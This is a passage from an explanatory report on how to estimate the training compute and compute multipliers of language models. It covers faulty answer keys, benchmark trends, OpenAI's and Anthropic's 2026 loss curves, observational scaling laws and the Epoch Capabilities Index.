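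The formula also leaves out the compute used for experiments. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a post by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan argues that compute may still be the most important resource in AI development, even if single training runs stay fairly small, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A recipe that took thousands of trial runs to find could have a high multiplier before it has saved its developer any compute overall.

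Reasoning at test time needs a different remedy, which is to give old and new models the same token limit. Reasoning can raise a score considerably, so if only the new model has time to reason, its multiplier will be too high. Adding the reasoning compute to the horizontal axis would not correct this, because the amount is too small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a set of 295 very hard mathematics problems, allows a model up to a million tokens per problem. A model with 40 billion active parameters that used them all would perform about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations over the whole test, a few millionths of a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Published scores often can't be compared at equal token limits. Epoch AI's capability index, for example, uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, because it is meant to measure the upper end of what a model can do.

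In mixture-of-experts models, the inactive parameters add no arithmetic but still hold some of what the model has learned. Counting all the parameters of Meta's open version of Muse Spark, instead of only the active ones, would make its compute estimate 19 times larger and its multiplier 19 times smaller. The active count is the right one for arithmetic, but the inactive parameters still take up memory on expensive chips. The studies mentioned earlier put the compute saving from this design at 2-fold to 20-fold, and part of that saving comes from using more memory in place of arithmetic. The multiplier therefore overstates the saving in money, and adjusting the operation count can't correct that.

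### Outside estimates for closed models

Developers of closed models usually publish neither N nor D, so outsiders have to infer the compute from other evidence. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explains how he estimated the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. He estimated the number of active parameters from the profit margin that Anthropic probably earns on running a model and an assumed figure for how much of the chips' capacity it uses. His original guesses were 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which makes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

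On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken less compute to train than many people thought. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took much less. Nesov lowered his guesses to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or about 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. This revision makes any multiplier calculated from his estimate four times larger, even though the models' scores had not changed.

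Overestimating a new model's compute makes its recipe look less efficient, while overestimating the reference family's compute makes newer recipes look more efficient. Only the developer can correct either error. McCandlish's statement helps only a little, because it gives an upper limit for most models and no exact figures. Nesov thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the limit. backslashN reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. The usual estimate for an open model covers only pretraining, so a chart that mixes the two puts Claude too far to the right and makes its multiplier too low.

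McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, but acknowledged that it can't see their figures, so even a leading laboratory has to guess where rival models belong on the compute axis.

Nesov also revised his assumption that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit number format, and now thinks it used 16-bit. An operation adds the same amount to the compute count in either format, but chips have typically performed 8-bit operations twice as fast, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform them 4.4 times as fast. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore save a lot of money without improving its compute multiplier.

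### How wrong answer keys bend the line

Faulty questions cause little trouble while models are weak, because the models would have failed most of them anyway. For a strong model they can make up most of the measured error. If a share f of the questions have wrong answer keys, and a model has an error rate of u on the sound questions, its measured error is

e = f + (1 − f) × u.

This assumes that no model ever gives the wrong answer in the key. As u falls towards zero, e approaches f.

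FrontierMath is an extreme example. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time it released the corrected version on 12 June, it had found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338, of which the 43 hardest make up Tier 4. Epoch AI's capability index uses an error rate of 43% for the old version of Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4.

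The next table uses f = 43% and assumes that errors on the sound questions follow a power law with the Llama 2 slope of 0.238. Each row then needs 18 times the compute of the row above it.

| Error on sound questions | Measured error | Slope between this row and the one above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.6% | |
| 40% | 65.8% | 0.102 |
| 20% | 54.4% | 0.065 |
| 10% | 48.7% | 0.038 |
| 5% | 45.9% | 0.021 |

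True error halves at every step, but measured error falls by 26% at the first step and only 6% at the last. On logarithmic axes, the line for measured error bends until it is nearly flat.

Suppose a researcher has reference models only for the first two rows and extends the line through them to the third row's compute. The line predicts a measured error of 48.9%. A new model with that compute and half the reference family's true error has a measured error of 48.7%. Its true multiplier is 18, but the chart gives 1.03. A floor of this kind lowers the charted multiplier when the line is fitted to weaker models and the new model is strong.

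If the reference family includes models in the flat stretch, the bias mostly disappears, because the faulty questions affect old and new models alike. The multiplier is still very sensitive to noise. Around a measured error of 48.7%, a difference of one percentage point in the error changes the multiplier by a factor of about 2, compared with 1.5 for a model with 10% error on a test without faults.

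Ho and colleagues combined benchmarks into one capability scale in 2025. They assumed that scores could reach 100% and mentioned faulty questions only in a footnote. Epoch AI now rescales scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. It divides scores on the old version of Tiers 1–3 by 0.57, so 50% becomes 88%. If a model has scores on both the old and corrected versions, the index uses only its score on the corrected version.

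Rescaling works well only if the share of faulty questions is known precisely. The May estimate of one third would convert the same 50% score to 75%, an error of 25% instead of 12%. At a slope of 0.238, that difference in the new model's error changes the multiplier by a factor of about 20. Rescaling the older models too would offset little of this, because faulty questions account for a smaller share of a weak model's error. Retesting every model on corrected questions is much safer, but it requires access to the old models.

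### Benchmarks without a steady trend

Even with a perfect answer key, scores may not follow a curve that can be extrapolated. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Findings of EMNLP, 2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had started with. They plotted performance against pretraining loss and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 tasks (39%). They sorted the other 28 into five patterns, each of which would affect a compute multiplier differently.

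| Pattern | What happens as loss improves | Effect on the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Scores get worse | The slope has the wrong sign, so a better model gets a multiplier below 1 |
| Nonmonotonic | Scores change direction | One score can correspond to two or more levels of compute |
| Trendless | Scores show no consistent change | The slope is near zero, so the multiplier can take almost any value |
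| Noisy | Scores improve, with a lot of scatter | The multiplier may be too high or too low |
| Breakthrough | Scores stay flat, then jump | A line fitted before the jump gives a multiplier that is far too high |

The irregular tasks include popular benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues trace the failures to the data, the task and the experimental set-up, and give examples in which changing one of these reverses a result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama appeared to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4 text, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. A compute-scaling line avoids this problem because it doesn't use loss, but the task and the set-up affect it just as much.

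To examine the set-up, they compared Gadre's results with 200 checkpoints from *DataDecide* on the ten tasks the two projects shared, measuring every model's loss on C4. Three tasks behaved differently in the two projects. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results, where the questions had fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*'s. MMLU scores rose in both, but the noise and the shape of the curve differed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in *DataDecide*'s, where the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Question format greatly changed the gap between old and new models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, and this comparison shows that it can also determine whether there is a line from which to measure that gap.

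The 39% figure probably overstates the problem for benchmarks that developers use in announcements. Many of the 46 tasks were too hard for Gadre's small models, and the average over the 17 that Gadre's team kept was quite predictable. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that the two projects may share unknown biases, and that better methods may make some of the irregular tasks predictable.

Before fitting the line, a researcher can plot the reference family's scores and leave out any benchmark on which they don't improve steadily, because no correction can fix a multiplier based on a trend that doesn't exist. The researcher has to choose the benchmarks before seeing the new model's scores, or they could pick the ones that give a flattering result. Averaging over many tasks also helps reduce noise. Llama 2's MMLU scores clearly improve steadily, although a plot of four models could hardly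 reveal anything subtler than a larger model scoring below a smaller one.

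## Comparing models by loss or by a scale built from many families

Researchers who distrust the benchmark line, but still want to know how much ability a developer gets from its compute, have tried measuring pretraining loss instead of test answers, or combining many tests and model families into one scale. Each substitute avoids some of the benchmark line's faults, but differences in training data complicate both.

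### OpenAI's loss record

In his post of 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that log-perplexity also inform shared safety standards. He describes a language model as a compressor trained on a huge body of text, and thinks most other AI methods use the intelligence this training produces. He published OpenAI's figures, measured on held-out code from its codebase, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

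GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Over a function of 100 tokens, that increase makes the exact text about ten billion times more probable.

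Loss has no chance level, answer key or lettered options, so it avoids many of the problems with benchmark error. OpenAI also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity, so a developer can't improve the figure by letting the model reason for longer.

It is much less clear which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but the link between loss and ability is known only in retrospect. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

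### The acceleration in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses over time. In this fit, Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The earlier rate of 0.022 a year is an average over a very uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than three years' worth of decline at that rate. It then hardly changed for almost three years, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 in pretraining, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must have come from later training and from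 reasoning models.

If compute grows at a steady rate and the recipe stays the same, loss falls by less each year under a power law. Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would therefore suggest a slowdown. Something else must have changed, such as the rate at which OpenAI increased its compute, the quality of its recipes, the data mix or the measurement itself.

A delayed increase in compute could explain much of the decline in loss. At Kaplan and colleagues' slope of about 0.05, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute with the same training recipe. Over the three and a half years since GPT-4, that is 2.8-fold growth a year, well below the 4.5-fold yearly growth in compute that Eli Lifland estimates. The total decline is therefore unremarkable for a company whose compute grew at the usual rate. The timing is odd, but OpenAI could have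 caused it by delaying larger pretraining runs while it worked on reasoning and then catching up in a few months.

This calculation is rough, partly because it ignores the loss that no training can remove. Suppose the part of the loss above that floor falls with a slope of 0.175, half the exponent in Schaeffer and colleagues' refit of Hoffmann's data. The required increase in compute is then 14-fold if the floor is 0.5 and 44-fold if the floor is 0.6. Either increase is compatible with a delayed scale-up. Better recipes therefore aren't needed to explain the fall, though OpenAI may have had them.

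The chart has dates on its horizontal axis, so it can't show whether the fall in loss came from more compute or from better recipes. To show greater training efficiency, a developer would have to plot loss against compute and fit a line to models trained with the older recipe. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) draws only the more modest conclusion stated in its title, which holds in either case.

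### What changes the loss besides the model

The third possible cause is a change in the data mix. OpenAI's newer training text may contain more code like the held-out sample, which would lower the loss on that sample much as training on test-like questions raises a benchmark score. Measuring the same models' loss on novels, medical papers and mathematics would show how widely the improvement extends.

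The measurement may have changed too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a function into 300 tokens and the new one splits it into 250. An old model with a loss of 0.90 per token has a total loss of 270 on the function. A new model that predicts the function equally well has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 1.08, so it looks 20% worse.

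An uncorrected change of this kind could have hidden real progress after GPT-4 and made the loss look flatter than it was. The remedy is easy:

loss per byte = total loss on the text / number of bytes in the text.

The bytes are the same whichever tokenizer a model uses. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

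### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. The curve starts with the first Claude model in 2023 and, as 机器之心 reports, ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

Plotting OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures on one chart would not show which company is ahead. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. But Held and colleagues found that the same models improve with compute at different rates on different subjects, so one company's curve could be steeper just because of the text it chose. The date of a sudden bend is probably more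 informative than the steepness on either side of it.

Measuring every model's loss on the same text sample would help, particularly if an outside body kept the sample secret and reported loss per byte. The models' training data mixes would still differ, and the choice of sample would still influence which developer looked most efficient, as it did in Magic's comparisons on mathematics and computer science papers. Using several samples from different fields would at least reveal this influence.

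In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit on AI development, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. AECI is the capability index that Anthropic uses.

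| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score, which is strong evidence against ranking finished models by loss. The figures are much weaker evidence against using loss to compare pretraining recipes. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and of the latter two, GPT-4.5 has both the lower loss and the higher score. Comparing models by loss also avoids crediting o3's pretraining recipe with a 22-point benchmark gain that came almost entirely from later work, as plotting its benchmark score against its pretraining compute would do.

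Kaplan also warns that developers could evade a limit by changing how they train or test a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A developer advertising its efficiency instead wants a low loss, and the easiest way to get one is to train on text that resembles the sample.

### When loss and capability scores disagree

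The loss of OpenAI's models bent sharply downward in 2026, but general capability indices show no matching break. METR compared the loss with two of these indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and MCI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe how MCI is constructed in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On 5 December, METR suggested that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, stresses that this is a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

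The idea is plausible because the two kinds of measure treat output differently. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token of a text that someone else wrote. Most capability tests let a model write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, and a model that can find and correct its own mistakes gains more from the extra length. A developer might first improve this skill without improving its pretraining, then improve pretraining while the skill advances more slowly. The capability index could then rise steadily even though the loss stayed flat for years and then fell suddenly.

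For an earlier period, Epoch AI found that several of its measures of capability rose faster once reasoning models appeared, but an index built only from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks, kept rising at the same rate. On that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tight conditions. Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated can therefore depend on the choice of test.

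### Observational scaling laws

A model family usually has only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoid this problem by using many families at once. They assume that all models draw on the same few capabilities but that families differ in how efficiently they convert compute into those capabilities.

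They began with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model, then the sum that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together account for about 97%. All eight benchmarks have positive weights in the first sum, from 0.08 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to 0.55 for GSM8K, so it resembles a general ability score. The other two sums mainly distinguish reasoning and programming from the other skills tested.

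For a model m in family f, the method then assumes

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f,

where S is the model's set of capability scores, θ_f is the family's rate of conversion and ν_f sets its starting level. The same capabilities predict performance on any other test through an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = σ(P), with P = β · S + α and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The constants β and α depend only on the test, and θ and ν depend only on the family. A model's capability scores come directly from its benchmark results, so the method can include models whose developers never disclosed their compute.

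Ruan and colleagues then express every model's ability in "Llama-2-equivalent" compute. They fit the line P = w × log C + b to the Llama 2 models and solve it for the compute at which Llama 2 would match the new model:

log C₂ = (P − b) / w.

This is the same step as in the ordinary compute-scaling line, with a combined score in place of a single benchmark.

A combined score does not remove the problem of unequal slopes. In the published lines for the first capability, the score is 0.52x − 0.92 for Llama 2 and 0.43x − 0.52 for Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, where x is the number of powers of ten above 10²¹ operations. At 10²³ operations, a Qwen 1.5 model scores 0.34. Llama 2 would need about 2.6 × 10²³ operations to reach that score, so the multiplier is 2.6. At 10²⁴ operations, the multiplier is 1.8 because the Llama 2 line is steeper.

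It also doesn't remove the problem of extrapolation. Pythia's line, 0.17x − 0.42, gives a higher score at 10²² operations than the Llama 2 line does. If both lines held at that scale, Pythia's recipe would be nearly twice as efficient as Llama 2's. But the smallest Llama 2 model used more than eight times that compute, and as compute decreases, real scores level off near chance while a straight line keeps falling.

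### Better predictions, same preparation

The method predicts well. In the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose tasks on which models had seemed to improve suddenly and unpredictably. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of that compute and left GSM8K out of the capability scores, to avoid making the prediction too easy. The table compares their method with a single curve fitted to the compute of all the families together, using root-mean-square error, a kind of average that counts large misses more heavily.

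| Task | Error using compute | Error using capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. On tests of AI agents, they predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models. For GSM8K, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

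This forecasts a score on a new test clearly better than pooling everyone's compute does. But it doesn't separate training efficiency from test preparation, because the capability scores are built from benchmark scores, which include the effect of any preparation the models had. GSM8K and MMLU have the largest weights in the first capability, 0.55 and 0.45. If practice raised only these two scores, by the 19.1 and 7.3 points that newer models led by in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, the first capability would rise by 0.138. On the Llama 2 line, that rise is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.8, even though the other six benchmarks are unaffected and dilute the effect of the practice.

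A family's slope, θ_f, probably depends partly on how much test-like text the family was trained on, and not only on how well its recipe converts compute into ability. Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 have very different slopes on the first capability (0.17, 0.52 and 0.43), but they followed very similar trends in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study after all three had been trained for the test. The two studies use different scores, so this comparison is inexact.

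Ruan and colleagues say that their laws don't carry over directly to pretraining decisions and don't account for leaked test questions or for differences in efficiency within a family. The assumption that every test depends on the same few capabilities can also fail when a developer changes its data mix. Phi-3-mini has a large advantage over Llama 2 on MMLU but none on trivia. A single general score would hide that difference, although three capability scores might capture some of it.

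### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI goes further and reduces each model to one number. Epoch AI currently fits it to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, all released since the start of 2023. The underlying method, from Ho, Denain and colleagues' 2025 work, gives each model m a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a:

score = σ(a × (c − d)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, after the correction for guessing. Fitting finds the values of a, c and d that best reproduce all the known scores together. No model needs to take every test. If one model has taken only easy tests and another only hard ones, they can be compared through models that have taken both kinds. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

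A line fitted to MMLU error is of little use once every new model correctly answers nearly all the questions that are free of errors. The index avoids this problem with single benchmarks because harder tests can be added to the same scale.

Preparation for one test still affects the result, especially near the top of the test's range. For example, on a hypothetical easy benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 135 scores 82%. If its developer adds similar questions to the training text and the score rises to 90%, that benchmark alone implies a capability of 142. The other benchmarks still imply 135, so the fitted value falls in between. With dozens of tests, practice on one has little influence, but practice that helps on many tests at once, such as choosing among lettered options, doesn't average out.

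The list of benchmarks has its own biases. Four of the 59 entries are versions or tiers of FrontierMath, and another 14, including MMLU and GSM8K, use scores reported by developers. Older models depend more on these 14 because nobody has run those models on most of the recent benchmarks. The index may therefore compare a score from Epoch AI's own tests with one from a company's launch table.

A single score also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between subjects. GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 with a score of 166. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that it led in mathematics but not in software engineering, so an index with more programming tests might have ranked another model first.

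An ECI score contains no information about compute, so turning a difference in capability into a compute multiplier still requires a slope from some reference family. The multiplier depends heavily on which family is used, as it did with the three LLaMA generations.

### The best score for the compute

Another option is to compare a new model with the best that anyone has achieved at each level of compute. Zhang and colleagues do this in *Prescriptive Scaling*, which appeared earlier for its evidence that most score boundaries barely move over time. For each benchmark, they fit an S-curve

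boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log C),

where C is the pretraining compute of the base model. The fit is deliberately lopsided. A model above the curve costs 0.98 times its distance from it, and a model below costs only 0.02 times its distance, so it takes 49 models below the curve to balance one equally far above it. The curve settles where about 2% of the models exceed it. Using the very best score at each level would make the curve depend on single outliers.

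At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary for scores after post-training is 42% on GPQA, 54% on MATH Level 5, 56% on MMLU Pro and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A company that has paid for a base model can use these figures to estimate what the model might score after good post-training.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the boundary for finished models nearly always rises with compute, whereas a base model with more compute often scores lower than one with less. This supports comparing models by the scores they can reach after further training rather than by their scores straight after pretraining. The argument for training every model before the test is similar, but here the developers chose the training themselves.

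The test of whether the boundary lasts is fairly loose. On the four benchmarks where the boundary held steady, it would still have passed if the share of newer models above the curve had doubled from 2% to 4%. Accounting for compute also reduced the average error by only 1.4 percentage points. Over all six benchmarks in later periods, the S-curve missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

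A larger check used 2,400 additional models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundary still capped the best scores on most benchmarks. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where the improvement came mostly from models trained with a lot of compute. A separate fit based on size and date estimated that the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU Pro. The MMLU Pro rise is consistent with a stable boundary for compute because developers now train small models on far more text. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses ten times the compute of one trained on 2 trillion.

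Zhang and colleagues looked for one form of test preparation in mathematics by comparing models' scores on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME. If AIME questions had leaked into training text, models released after the competition should do better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. The 90 models showed a small difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The check can't detect general practice on competition mathematics, which would raise both scores.

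As a reference, the boundary has one clear advantage over a single older family. The models near it probably include those most heavily prepared for the test, so a new model gets less credit for preparation that others have already had. But comparing a model with the boundary can't show which part of its recipe helped. The curve also levels off at y₀ + L, so a new model that scores above that ceiling has no finite compute multiplier. And the horizontal axis leaves out post-training compute, which is sometimes what put a model on the boundary.

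### One line through everyone's models

The simplest way to use many families is to fit a single line to all their models. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* does this for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, and finds that scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ operations. Below that level, most models score no better than guessing, and some score worse because they get the required answer format wrong. Mistral 7B scored 14% on questions with four options, where guessing would average 25%. On MATH Level 5, the increase is about 17 points, but scores vary much more around the line.

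The pooled line is a fair description of how scores and compute have risen together. It is a poor reference for efficiency because it mixes the effect of compute with the effect of time. Suppose that, with a fixed recipe, ten times the compute adds b points, that better recipes add c points a year, and that compute grows by g powers of ten a year. If every developer follows this pattern, the slope of the pooled line is

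b + c / g.

With b = 8, c = 2.6 and compute growing 4.5-fold a year (g = 0.65), the pooled slope is 12. A new model that scores 8 points above the line then gets a multiplier of 10^(8/12), or about 4.6, although a developer using the older recipe would need ten times the compute to gain those points. The line can also be too flat if many recent small models combine a good recipe with little compute, because they raise its left end. Epoch AI notes that newer models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones with the same compute.

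Epoch AI's table shows how far individual models stray from the line. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% with about 10²⁴ operations, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, DeepSeek's recipe comes out more than 100 times as efficient. Sampling error in the two scores could change that figure by a factor of two in either direction, and GPT-4's compute is a rough estimate. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same estimated compute but scored 38% and 45%. That difference would make Llama 3.1 almost four times as efficient, though much of it could be noise.

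Some of the best models are missing because nobody outside the companies that made them knows their compute. The chart omits OpenAI's o1, for example, because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for it. The pooled line is a low standard for a new model to beat because it passes through the middle of a group that excludes some of the best models and includes some that could not follow the answer format. A model can score well above the line and still fall short of the best score others have achieved with the same compute.
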